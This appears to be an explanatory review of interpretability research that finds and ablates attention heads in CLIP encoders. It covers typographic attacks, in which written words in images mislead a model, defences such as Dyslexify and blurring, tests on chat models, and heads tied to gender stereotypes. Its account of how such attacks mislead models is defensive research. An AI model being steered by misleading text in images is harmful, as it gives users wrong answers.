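Suppose heads A and B both detect the word "pizza" on the note, and head C, in a later layer, copies the word to the CLS vector. The encoder gives the wrong answer if C and at least one of A and B are switched on. C also passes on information about the shapes of objects. The accuracy losses below are invented.

| Heads off | Still answers "pizza"? | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
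|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.3 points |
| B | Yes | 0.3 points |
| C | No | 8 points |
| A and B | No | 0.8 points |

A search that selects only heads whose removal helps by itself skips A and B, because switching off either one alone changes nothing. It then selects C and stops. This cut is the smallest possible, but it lowers accuracy ten times as much as switching off A and B together. Both cuts are minimal in the sense above, because neither contains a head that could be switched back on without losing the effect.

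Having the fewest components and doing the least harm are therefore different goals. If $R(S)$ is the rate of the unwanted behaviour with set $S$ off, and $H(S)$ is the loss of wanted behaviour, the engineer's problem is

$$\text{minimise } H(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(S) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the rate they are willing to accept. The number of heads in $S$ doesn't appear. It is often a reasonable stand-in for harm, since removing less usually damages less, but in this example it picks the wrong cut.

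A greedy search can still find A and B if it runs in the other direction. It starts with all three heads off and switches them back on one at a time, keeping each on unless the behaviour returns. If it tries C first, the answer "pizza" stays away, so C stays on. Switching on either A or B then brings the answer back, so both stay off. If the search tries A and B first, it ends with C off instead. A sensible order is thus to start with the heads that do the most useful work. (The greedy search in *Dyslexify*, which the next section describes, goes through heads in order of an attention score.)

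Combining ablation with causal tracing would also reveal A and B. Restoring either one in a run with blurred writing brings the word back, because C then receives it as usual. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this difference between ablation and restoration, describing a circuit as a combination of logic gates. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, as C needs only A or B, while an AND gate needs all of them. Ablation finds the inputs of AND gates but can miss those of OR gates, and restoration does the reverse. A component that matters only when restored is therefore probably an input to an OR gate. In the language models studied, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function.

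Chen and colleagues also show why a published circuit can be a poor guide to which components to delete. The smallest set that preserves a behaviour includes every input of an AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. Deleting one input is enough to disable an AND gate, but disabling an OR gate requires deleting all of its inputs. If a behaviour needs C and at least one of A and B, the smallest circuit would therefore leave out either A or B as redundant, although removing the behaviour without touching C requires deleting both.

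Hadad and colleagues prove a more general relation between the two kinds of set. If adding components never makes a sufficient set insufficient, the smallest cut is the smallest set that shares at least one component with every sufficient set. In the example, every sufficient set contains C and at least one of A and B, so C alone is the smallest cut. A and B together also form a cut, but a larger one. This relation gives a way to search for the smallest cut without trying every subset, but the team has tested the approach only on small image classifiers.

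### What to put in place of a component's output

All these definitions depend on what "off" means. Suppose that a head's output along some direction is 5 for ordinary photos and 9 for photos with writing, and that a quarter of the photos in a reference set contain writing. The usual operations then give these values:

| Operation | Ordinary photo | Photo with writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
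| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 6 | 6 |
| Resampled ablation | 5 or 9 at random | 5 or 9 at random |
| Value from the same photo without writing | 5 | 5 |
| Scaling by 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sign reversal | −5 | −9 |

Zero ablation assumes that zero is a neutral output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary, since nothing in training makes it neutral. In the example, the later layers have only received values of 5 or 9 from this head. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains how zero ablation can give misleading results. All components read from and write to the same residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can give a relevant one an input unlike any it received in training. In that paper's experiments, models under zero ablation needed more of their components to keep performing well.

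Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set, which is usually closer to the output's normal values. But the average may be a value that never occurs, like the 6 in the table, and it depends on the reference set. If every reference photo contained writing, the average would be 9, and "switching off" the head would add a signal for writing to every picture. The average may also need to be specific to the position in the input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes it separately for each token position, over 20,000 samples. The paper's own method, optimal ablation, instead uses the constant that minimizes the model's loss. Any loss that remains is then less likely to come from a poor choice of constant.

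Resampled ablation replaces the head's output with its output for a randomly chosen input. The head really produces such values, but they may not fit the rest of the computation. For example, the inserted value may signal writing in a photo that has none. The method is a reasonable test but a poor repair, because the same photo could get a different answer each time it is uploaded. The most precise replacement is the value from a matched photo without writing, since it leaves the encoding of ordinary photos unchanged. But a deployed encoder can't use it, because nobody has a clean version of a newly uploaded photo.

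Scaling keeps the direction of the output and reduces its size, which assumes that a weaker signal is a harmless one. The difference between 0.5 and 0.9 is still there for later layers to pick up. Sign reversal assumes that the opposite of an unwanted output is a wanted one. It moves the output twice as far as zero ablation does, and so has the greatest risk of producing states the model has never been in. (Unsafe Weights Manipulation, a method for reducing unsafe content that a later section covers, applies it to individual weights.)

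Deleting weights makes a change permanent. Setting a head's share of the attention block's output matrix to zero has exactly the same effect as zero ablation. Making mean ablation permanent also requires adding the stored average back in. Deleting only some of a head's weights produces a new, distorted output, and ablating the whole head doesn't test the effect of that output.

The choice of replacement can change which components seem to matter. Hadad and colleagues searched for sufficient circuits in four small image classifiers, using zero or mean ablation for everything outside the circuit. They then checked whether each circuit still matched the full model across all the replacement values that inputs in a small region could produce. Only 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation did, and 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation, depending on the classifier. Circuits with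 a mathematical guarantee passed in every case and were about the same size. But each took between three and 90 minutes to find, while the others took a fraction of a second, and the verification software can't yet handle the largest models.

### The Attention Ablation Technique

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, searched for attention heads whose removal improves CLIP's ordinary retrieval. This is the same search problem as finding the heads responsible for an unsafe association. They measured mean recall, which averages how often the right item appears among the top 1, top 5 and top 10 results.

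They first ablated each of the 144 heads in the ViT-B version of Chinese-CLIP, a CLIP model trained on Chinese captions, one at a time and tested the model on 1,000 image-text pairs. The most helpful removal raised mean recall from 79.9% to 81.1%, while the most harmful lowered it by 3.7 points. The 1.2-point gain is the best of 144 results on one small set, so chance probably inflates it. In a fairer test, they ablated all the heads whose individual removal had helped and used new pairs. Mean recall rose from 81.1% to 82.6%.

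The ablation multiplies the head's attention to the image patches by 0.1, then rescales all its attention weights so that they add up to 1 again. Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to the CLS token and 90% to the patches. Afterwards, the CLS token gets 53% and the patches still get 47%. This weakens the head without switching it off, and its output remains a weighted average of vectors it normally reads. Recall peaked at a factor of 0.1 and declined as the factor approached 0.02.

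Selecting heads one at a time has the weakness of the search that found only head C, so Lin and colleagues devised two methods that choose heads jointly. One is a genetic algorithm. It represents a choice of heads as a string of 144 zeros and ones, where 1 means "ablate", and starts with 48 such strings. Each string gets a score:

$$F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( S^{i}_{pos} - \max_{j} S^{i,j}_{neg} \right)$$

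$S^{i}_{pos}$ is the similarity between caption $i$ and its own picture, and the second term is the caption's similarity to the most similar wrong picture from a list. The list contains the pictures that the intact model confuses most with that caption, plus some random pictures that change every generation. The algorithm makes each new generation by swapping sections between pairs of strings, favoring those with high scores, and flipping some digits. It can find a pair like A and B because some strings ablate both at once, but it isn't guaranteed to, since it examines at most 4,800 of about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible choices in up to 100 generations.

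The other method uses gradients. Each head gets its own suppression factor,

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5\alpha_i}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is a number that training adjusts while all of CLIP's weights stay fixed. Every $\alpha_i$ starts at 1, which makes $\beta_i$ about 0.99, so at first the heads work almost normally. Training with CLIP's usual contrastive loss then lowers the factor for heads that make matching harder. The 5 in the exponent pushes the factors towards 0 or 1. For ViT-B, this took two minutes on eight graphics cards, compared with 30 for the genetic algorithm. However, it follows small improvements and can get stuck. If weakening A alone or B alone changes nothing, there is no slope to follow.

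On the new pairs, both joint searches did better than one-by-one selection:

| Heads ablated in Chinese-CLIP (ViT-B) | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| None | 81.1% |
| All heads that helped individually | 82.6% |
| Genetic algorithm | 83.8% |
| Gradient search | 84.3% |

The genetic algorithm ablated between 28% and 40% of all heads, depending on the model. Such large sets are to be expected, because the score rewards good retrieval and ignores the number of heads. The paper does not compare these results with ablating the same number of random heads, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on which heads are chosen. In the last third of the generations, the score kept rising after recall on new data had stopped improving, which suggests that the search was overfitting to its 1,000 examples.

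An engineer could use the same search to target an unsafe association by changing the score to reward a lower rate of the unwanted behaviour and penalise lost accuracy. The result would depend on which abilities the score includes. Lin and colleagues used everyday photos to choose which heads to ablate in the English CLIP. Ablating them raised the share of queries for which the right picture ranked first from 74.8% to 77.4% on similar photos from another benchmark, but lowered it from 27.7% to 20.3% on pictures of program code.

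## Attention heads that read text in images

Research on the typographic attack has gone further than research on any other unsafe association, from locating the responsible heads to releasing edited encoders. Hufe and colleagues did this work in Dyslexify (ICLR 2026). They searched five OpenCLIP models for the attention heads that carry a written word to the CLS token, switched those heads off, and measured what the models gained and lost.

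### Where the word arrives

Hufe and colleagues first narrowed the search with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of the entries in an internal vector, in this case the CLS vector. At each layer, they used one probe to predict the object in a picture from ImageNet-100-typo and another to predict the wrong label printed on it. Accuracy on the object rose gradually across layers, while accuracy on the printed word stayed low in the early layers, rose steeply in the second half of the model, and ended above 99% in all five models.

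Attention blocks generally raised the probes' accuracy and MLP blocks lowered it, so the team limited its search to attention heads. This evidence is correlational, because a probe can detect information that the encoder never uses. The probes also covered only the CLS token, so they would not show if an MLP block helped assemble letters into a word at the patches before any head copied the result.

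### The typographic attention score

The next step ranks the heads by how much of their attention falls on text. The team took 10,000 photos that contained little writing and printed words along the bottom edge, in the lowest two rows of patches. Write $\alpha_t(x)$ for the attention that a head's CLS position pays to patch $t$ of picture $x$. The head's typographic attention score is

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} \alpha_t(x)}{\sum_{t \in \text{all patches}} \alpha_t(x)}$$

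Suppose that, for one picture, a head gives 40% of its attention to the CLS token itself, 45% to the patches with text and 15% to the other patches. That picture adds 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, to the head's score. In ViT-B, which cuts a picture into 14 rows of patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would get 2/14, or about 0.14.

In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the model. The word probe's accuracy began to rise only after the layers that contain these heads.

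The score has two weaknesses. Because the text is always at the bottom, a head that attends to the bottom of every image gets a high score even if it does not respond to text. The formula also leaves out attention to the CLS token, so a head that puts 99% of its attention on that token and 1% on the text gets the highest possible score while copying almost nothing from the text.

The top-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6, appears to respond to writing. It attended more to the patches in pictures with printed labels than to those in the originals. The originals fell into two groups, and those with high patch attention contained watermarks or copyright tags. When an image contains no text, the head seems to direct its attention to the CLS token, a pattern called an attention sink. When a picture with a printed label is compared with one without, the labeled picture has higher patch attention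 88.7% of the time.

### Choosing the heads to switch off

Dyslexify then goes through the heads from the highest score to the lowest, testing each by ablation. For each head, it measures accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures and on the attacked versions, with that head off in addition to those already chosen. It follows three rules:

1. If accuracy on attacked pictures doesn't rise, skip the head.
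2. If accuracy on ordinary pictures has dropped by 1 percentage point or more from the intact model, stop without adding the head.
3. If ten heads in a row have been useless, stop.

Here is an invented run for a model that starts at 52.0% on attacked pictures and 80.0% on ordinary ones:

| Head tried | Attacked pictures | Ordinary pictures | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58.0% | 79.9% | Switch off |
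| Second | 57.8% | 79.9% | Skip |
| Third | 63.0% | 79.5% | Switch off |
| Fourth | 64.0% | 78.9% | Stop |

The search never tries the fifth head, even if switching it off would have helped without doing any harm. Because the search is greedy, it also misses pairs of heads that help only when both are switched off.

The ablation sets to zero only what a chosen head adds to the CLS vector, so the head still writes to the patches. This makes sense for classification, since the image embedding comes from the CLS vector alone. However, the patches still hold the word, and a head that has not been ablated can still copy it.

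The search took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L on one high-end graphics card. Hufe and colleagues report that a much smaller random sample of images gives nearly the same circuits.

### Turning the attack up and down

To test whether the chosen heads cause the misreading, the team changed where they look. They set each head's attention to the CLS token to a fixed share $c$ and rescaled its attention to the patches to fill the rest:

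$$\alpha'_{cls} = c, \qquad \alpha'_t = (1-c)\,\frac{\alpha_t}{\sum_s \alpha_s}$$

They repeated this for values of $c$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Raising $c$ made the written word less likely as the answer and the real object more likely, while lowering it strengthened the attack. Since the pictures and weights stayed the same, the change in attention must have caused the change in the answers. The experiment is also more informative than switching the heads off, because it moves the behaviour in both directions.

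Weakening the attack by redirecting these heads doesn't show that they are special. Other late heads probably carry some information about the written word too, so redirecting a random set might also weaken the attack. Hufe and colleagues report no control using random heads from the same layers. Such a control would be useful because switching off random heads sometimes helped in the Waterbirds experiment too.

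### Results on five models

The table lists the models from smallest to largest. The gains and losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Heads off | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-typo | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | +12.0 | +31.1 | +14.5 | +19.9 | +0.6 |
| ViT-L | 29 | +16.6 | +10.0 | +14.5 | +20.3 | −0.2 |
| ViT-H | 24 | +15.2 | +26.7 | +21.8 | +21.3 | −0.3 |
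| ViT-G | 29 | +12.0 | +9.4 | +16.4 | +22.1 | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | +11.9 | +20.0 | +21.8 | +16.7 | −0.3 |

According to the paper, the circuits make up 4.5% to 10.1% of all heads. The 10.1% figure is for ViT-L and is based on 288 heads, but ViT-L has 384, so the share is 7.6%.

The search used ImageNet-100 and its attacked version, so the gains on the three sets of real Post-it notes are better evidence. They show that heads chosen with printed labels also matter for handwriting. On two other ordinary benchmarks, which cover dishes and aircraft models, all changes were below 1 point except in ViT-L, which lost 1.2 points on dishes and 1.7 on aircraft.

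In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) independently tested Dyslexify on ViT-B with 8,558 attacked images from three other collections. Accuracy rose by 27.6 points to 64.8%. The edit corrected 57.9% of the errors caused by the attacks and introduced errors in 1.9% of the answers that had been right despite the attack. The defence therefore partly carries over to attacks that its designers didn't use.

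Hufe and colleagues also applied the method to WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L for diagnosing skin lesions. On one melanoma test set, printed labels cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the edit restored it to 81.4%. Accuracy without an attack barely changed (84.4%). The edit helped less on HAM10k, which has seven possible diagnoses. The attack lowered accuracy there from 35.7% to 19.5%, and the edit raised it only to 24.4%. The edit also raised accuracy by 4.5 points on HAM10k pictures without added text, which the researchers don't explain.

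### Is the loss of reading collateral damage?

These models are also worse at reading, as expected of encoders that ignore writing. The team tested them on IIIT5K, a set of pictures of words, by having each model pick the right word from a list. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how much of the ImageNet-100 accuracy lost to the attack was recovered by the edit.

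| Model | Words read, intact | Words read, edited | Attack loss won back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% | 73% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% | 73% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% | 72% |
| ViT-G | 65.1% | 51.4% | 60% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | 72% |

These scores are for the shorter word list. With a longer list, the models lost between 9 and 20 points.

Collateral damage means the loss of wanted behaviour, so whether a reduced ability to read counts as damage depends on who uses the encoder. A skin-lesion classifier has little need to read, so for its users the loss is simply the intended effect. A moderation filter, however, needs to read to catch hateful slogans in pictures. Hufe and colleagues likewise recommend the edited models only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the usefulness of reading.

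An ideal edit would stop the encoder from naming an object by the word written on it but leave it able to read a shop sign. Dyslexify removes some of that reading ability. Part of this loss may be avoidable, because the table shows that ViT-B and ViT-H recovered almost the same share of the attack loss, yet ViT-B lost 30 points of word recognition and ViT-H only 12. Two possible explanations, both untested, are that the search switched off heads in ViT-B that matter for reading but contribute little to the attack, or that ViT-H, the larger model, has more heads that can read a word when nothing else is in the picture.

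In similar work on chat models, the loss of reading is the goal. *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* reports that switching off units selective for written words impairs reading but leaves general visual and language comprehension intact. This supports the idea that reading is partly separate from other abilities in these models, as it must be for an edit to remove reading without damaging the rest.

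### Blurring the text instead

A much simpler defence is to use blurring to hide the writing before the encoder receives the picture. Hufe and colleagues added a test of this at a reviewer's suggestion, described in the second section, and blurring beat Dyslexify on ImageNet-100-typo at every model size.

| Model | No defence | Dyslexify | Blur | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
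| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 80.5% |

Blurring also changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 0.3 points. Combining the two defences brought no real benefit over blurring alone.

The team replies that blurring has to run on every picture, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no computation afterwards. They also point out that we learn nothing from blurring about how the model works. The first point matters to anyone who processes millions of pictures. The second is a good reason to do the research, but not a reason for an engineer to choose the edited encoder.

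A stronger reply would be that the test favours blurring because it uses labels printed in common fonts, which a text detector finds easily. The paper gives no blur results for the handwritten Post-it notes. The blur also has to make the words illegible. Lu and colleagues tested two chat models with milder changes to the text's appearance, such as light blur, lower contrast or a different font. These raised average accuracy on 600 attacked pictures only from 57.1% to 64.6%. Deleting the words or changing their meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for clean pictures.

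Defense-Prefix, another defence for CLIP, leaves the image encoder unchanged and trains an extra vector that goes before the class names in the text prompt. In Hufe and colleagues' comparison on ViT-L, the better method depended on the test set. Dyslexify scored higher than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% to 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% to 71.8%) but much lower on Disentangling (60.6% to 82.8%).

### Scoring heads with random directions

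Dyslexify's score records where a head looks but not what it copies from there. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, combine the two. Let $v_j$ be the vector that a head would copy from position $j$, and let $u$ be a direction in the space of the head's outputs. Then $V_j = u \cdot v_j$ is how much position $j$ offers along that direction, and $F = \sum_j \alpha_j V_j$ is how much the head puts out. If the head's raw attention score for position $j$ (the number before the softmax) is $s_j$, the output changes with it at the rate

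$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j (V_j - F)$$

This is positive if the value at position $j$ is greater than the head's current output, so more attention there would increase the output. In a made-up example, a head gives 50% of its attention to the CLS token, 30% to a patch with text and 20% to a patch with a cat, with values of 0, 2 and 1. Then $F$ is 0.8, the text patch scores 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, and the cat patch scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The normalised score is the text patch's share of their sum, 0.36/0.40, or 0.9. With more patches, the method sets negative scores to zero and averages over the text patches and the other patches separately.

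Liu and colleagues draw directions at random instead of training a network to find meaningful ones, as other researchers would. They draw 16 for each dimension of the head's output and average the scores. They argue that with enough draws, some directions will line up with the concept of text by chance. But the average may not depend on those directions. Random directions favour no concept, so averaging over many of them gives each patch a score of roughly its attention weight times the distance between $v_j$ and the head's actual output. The score would then measure how much text patches stand out in what the head copies, whether or not any direction represents text. This would also explain why four different sets of random draws gave nearly the same results.

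The method scores heads only in the last fifth of the layers and selects those scoring more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. It needs 1,280 pictures with text added at a random edge, rather than at the fixed position used in Dyslexify's test pictures. Scoring takes less than a minute per model and requires no class labels. The scores are attributions, so the causal evidence again comes from the intervention, which directs all of the selected heads' CLS attention to the CLS token. This is Hufe and colleagues' shift with $c = 1$.

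| Average over five models | Dyslexify | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 68.5% | 71.7% |
| Disentangling | 70.7% | 78.7% |
| PAINT | 72.2% | 74.7% |
| Ordinary ImageNet-100 | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The newer method generally did better than Dyslexify on attacked pictures, except with ViT-L on RTA-100 and PAINT, and both methods lost about half a point on ordinary pictures. Liu and colleagues also counted how often each model answered with the written word. For ViT-H on RTA-100, this fell from 42.0% to 14.4%, so most of the gain comes from ignoring the text. Switching off only four heads in that model raised accuracy from 53.4% to 66.5%, and switching off 15 raised it to about 76%. The paper reports no word-recognition scores, so the effect on the models' ability to read is unknown.

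In a second paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the team suppressed a selected head only when its output for a picture was unusually large compared with its output for pictures without text. In ViT-bigG, this cut the accuracy loss on ordinary pictures from 2.9 points to 0.4 for one way of selecting heads. Average accuracy under attack fell slightly, for example from 69.9% to 67.7% on RTA-100. The method protects accuracy on pictures without text, but it probably does not preserve the model's ability to read, because a useful sign would trigger the suppression just as an attack does.

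### Chat models read the patches too

A chat model that accepts pictures usually passes the image encoder's patch vectors to its language model. Dyslexify changes only what the heads write to the CLS token, so the vectors for patches that show the word "pizza" still encode that word. The edit can affect these vectors only indirectly, through what they copy back from the CLS token in later layers. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the method's value for chat models, which they didn't test.

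Chat models do need protection from misleading text in images. Lu and colleagues tested four of them on SELF, a collection of images with misleading text that a model wrote to suit each one. GPT-4.1-mini did best, answering 54.8% of the questions correctly, while InternVL3.5-8B answered only 4.5% correctly. On a collection with simpler attacks, GPT-4.1-mini got 99% right. These are small models from 2025 or earlier, so larger current models may resist such attacks better.

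Liu and colleagues tried to carry their method over to seven chat models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Many of these have no CLS token, so the team scored the heads by what they copy to the first patch, in the top left corner, which they expected to act as a substitute. They then set the selected heads' outputs to zero at every position. On RIO-Bench, a set of questions about pictures with misleading text, accuracy changed as follows:

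| Chat model | Intact | Heads off | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.95% | 63.92% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11% | 71.69% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.98% | 66.11% | 1.13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.24% | 58.47% | 0.23 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07% | 53.08% | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.35% | 46.07% | 1.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.24% | 49.78% | 1.53 |

These gains are small next to the 8 to 36 points that the same approach gained in CLIP classification, though the abstract calls them substantial. Accuracy on clean pictures changed by between −0.3% and +0.6%, so for the InternVL models the gain is no larger than the side effects. The paper has no random-head control for these models either. One likely reason for the weak effect is that a patch showing letters contains them from the start, and the language model receives that patch directly. Switching off the heads that move text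 elsewhere can't remove the letters from that patch.

Lu and colleagues got much better results by changing the picture. Their method prompts the chat model to identify text in the image that could affect its answer, then makes two edited versions of the image with different irrelevant words in place of that text. If both versions produce the same answer, the method accepts it; otherwise, it keeps the original answer. Overall accuracy on their attacks rose by 13 to 31 points. But on questions that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its normal score, and 40% when a single edited version was used.

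## Attention heads that carry gender and age stereotypes

Researchers can look for the heads behind a stereotype by starting from words, because photos of people don't come in the matched pairs that tests of typographic attacks rely on. They check which heads move image embeddings towards the embedding of "man" or "woman", switch those heads off, and measure whether the encoder still sorts people by gender.

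Yasser and colleagues did this with the ViT-L/14 version of OpenCLIP and the 42 FACET occupations for which they had measured Cramér's V. The intact model labels 64.3% of the photos correctly. It labels 39.4% of male doctors and 78.2% of female doctors as nurses.

### Scoring heads against words

The team wrote five short texts for every occupation and demographic group. The texts for women are "Female person", "Woman", "Feminine face", "Female individual" and "She". The text encoder turns each text into a vector. The team scaled each vector to length 1 and averaged the five to get the group's prototype. Gender has three prototypes (male, female, non-binary) and so does age (young, middle, older).

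Next, they averaged each head's contribution to the image embedding over all photos of one occupation, and compared this average with the prototypes by cosine similarity. These are invented similarities for one head, averaged over the doctors:

| Prototype | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.08 |
| Female | 0.14 |
| Male | 0.05 |
| Non-binary | 0.04 |

A head becomes a candidate if it passes two thresholds for at least one occupation:

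$$|S_{occ}| > \tau_{occ}, \qquad |S_{d_1}| - |S_{d_2}| > \tau_{gap}$$

$S_{occ}$ is the similarity with the occupation's own prototype, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two demographic prototypes with the largest absolute similarities. The first condition drops heads that are barely related to the occupation. The second drops heads that respond to all demographic groups alike. In the example, the gap is 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09, so the head passes if $\tau_{gap}$ is 0.05 and $\tau_{occ}$ is 0.03.

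This score is an attribution, and it depends on who appears in the photos. For example, a head's output might point towards "man" for every man and equally far towards "woman" for every woman. FACET has 180 male and 179 female doctors, so the two directions nearly balance and the gap for doctors is close to zero. It has 598 male and 158 female craftsmen, so the average for craftsmen leans towards "man" and the same head may pass. The score finds heads that represent gender, but it can't show that they link gender to a job.

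*Pruning the Paradox*, by Madasu, Lal and Howard, uses another score, the Concept Consistency Score, which is based on how well a head's text labels agree with one another.

### Setting the thresholds and checking the labels

Yasser and colleagues tried 40 values of $\tau_{gap}$ and 60 of $\tau_{occ}$, which makes 2,400 pairs. For each pair, they ablated every head that passed and measured V and accuracy. They kept the pair with the lowest V among those that didn't reduce accuracy. For gender, this left four of the 384 heads: two in layer 21, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23. (They number the layers from 0, so layer 23 is the last.)

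As a second check, they ran TextSpan with the six demographic prototypes and the 42 occupations added to its pool of about 3,500 general descriptions. If "female" is among a head's top 20 labels, it ranks above thousands of descriptions of colours, shapes and places. This happened with head 4 in layer 23, whose labels include "A photo of a woman" and the male prototype. The labels are also correlational, but they are based on variation between pictures rather than an average per occupation, so they would also detect the balanced head described above.

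The causal test is mean ablation, which replaces each head's term in the final sum with its average over all the photos. As in the Waterbirds experiment, it does this without recomputing the later layers. That hardly matters for the head in the last layer, since only one MLP block comes after it. For the other three heads, actually removing them from the network could have a different effect.

### Four heads against random ones

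This study has the control that the work on text-reading heads lacked. Heads in the last layers have the largest direct effect on the output, so four heads drawn from anywhere in the encoder would probably change little and make any late heads look special. Yasser and colleagues therefore drew random heads from the same layers ten times, each time taking two from layer 21 and one each from layers 22 and 23.

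| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Cramér's V for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| The four selected heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads, same layers | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over the ten draws. The fall in V is more than nine times the spread among random sets, so it depends on which heads are turned off. The gain in accuracy, about 107 of the 25,416 photos, is less certain because it is only two standard deviations above the random average.

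The global V of 0.381 is strange, though. The team describes the V in its threshold search as an average over the significantly biased classes, but 0.381 is too high for that, because only two of the 19 classes have a V above 0.30. It more likely comes from one large table of gender against predicted label, with all occupations pooled. In that case, even a perfect classifier would score well above 0. If it saw 90 male and 10 female soldiers, and 10 male and 90 female nurses, and labelled them all correctly, V would be 0.8. Part of the 0.381 may then reflect the gender split within each occupation in FACET's photos, which no edit should remove, and the global figure would understate how much the stereotyping has weakened.

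### The doctor class

V within a single occupation doesn't have this problem, because everyone in the table does the same job. Here is what happened to the doctors:

| Heads ablated | V | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 37.2% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| Layer 23, head 4 | 0.237 | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
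| Layer 21, head 2 | 0.355 | 36.7% | 39.4% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| Layer 21, head 10 | 0.356 | 37.8% | 38.9% | 16.2% | 73.7% |
| Layer 22, head 14 | 0.402 | 36.7% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.8% |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

The model correctly labelled 24 of the 179 female doctors before the ablation and 53 after it. It labelled 41 fewer of them as nurses, so roughly 29 of those 41 moved to the correct label and 12 to another wrong one. The men's results barely changed. One would expect this pattern if the heads had made the model less likely to label women as doctors, but it would be odd if the ablation had only made the model's answers more random.

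Turning off only the head in the last layer produces most of this effect. It accounts for 23 of the 29 additional women and reduces V by 0.162, compared with 0.187 for all four heads. Turning off head 14 in layer 22 doesn't help for doctors, and for craftsmen it reduces V by only 0.004. That head is in the set because it passed the thresholds, and nobody tested whether the set would work as well without it. By the definitions given earlier, the four heads aren't a cut, let alone a minimal one, because the model still labels more than half of the female doctors as nurses when all four are off.

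The paper reports the random control only for the global figures, so it is unknown how far random late heads would shift the doctors, although 29 people out of 179 is a lot for a change that does not shift the men.

### Where the errors go

Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, the largest drop of any class with a significant gender difference, and the model now labels more of them as doctors. Of the 19 classes, 11 improved, 7 got worse and one stayed the same. Average accuracy rose from 58.1% to 58.7%.

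A small example shows why gains and losses come together. Suppose a head adds +2 in the direction of "doctor" rather than "nurse" when the photo shows a man, and −2 when it shows a woman. If the photos contain three men for every woman, the head's average is +1, and mean ablation gives every photo that value. The head no longer separates men from women, but every photo of a woman moves 3 units towards "doctor", including photos of nurses. The intact model recognised 83.1% of female nurses and 44.9% of male ones, so some of its right answers on nurses probably depended on gender, and the ablation could make those answers wrong.

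The result is similar for craftsmen. Turning off the four heads raises the share of women the model labels correctly from 31.6% to 41.1% and lowers the share of men from 41.5% to 38.6%. Because there are far more men, that is about 15 more women and 17 fewer men, so the model recognises about as many craftsmen as before. The gap between women and men is smaller and now slightly favours women.

Yasser and colleagues therefore call ablation a diagnostic instrument and advise against treating it as a method of debiasing. Ablation shows that a head's output influences the labels, but it doesn't produce a neutral classifier, since removing a bias towards one group's typical jobs can leave a bias towards the other's. It also removes everything else the head contributes along with the gender signal. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues,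 2026) looks for individual neurons tied to social attributes, which could in principle allow a narrower intervention.

### Age

The same procedure picked three heads for age, but ablating them had little effect. Global V for age went from 0.224 to 0.222, while ablating random heads from the same layers raised it to 0.226 on average. The largest age gap is among guards, where the intact model recognises 89.3% of the young and 44.8% of the old. With the three heads ablated, the gap remained, at 89.9% and 44.8%, and V for guards rose from 0.238 to 0.247. FACET has only 29 older guards, of whom the model recognised 13, so a rise that small could easily be noise.

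Yasser and colleagues suggest that the encoder may spread information about age over many heads, so that no three of them matter much. They also acknowledge that their ranking may not work for age, and the failed search can't distinguish between the two explanations.

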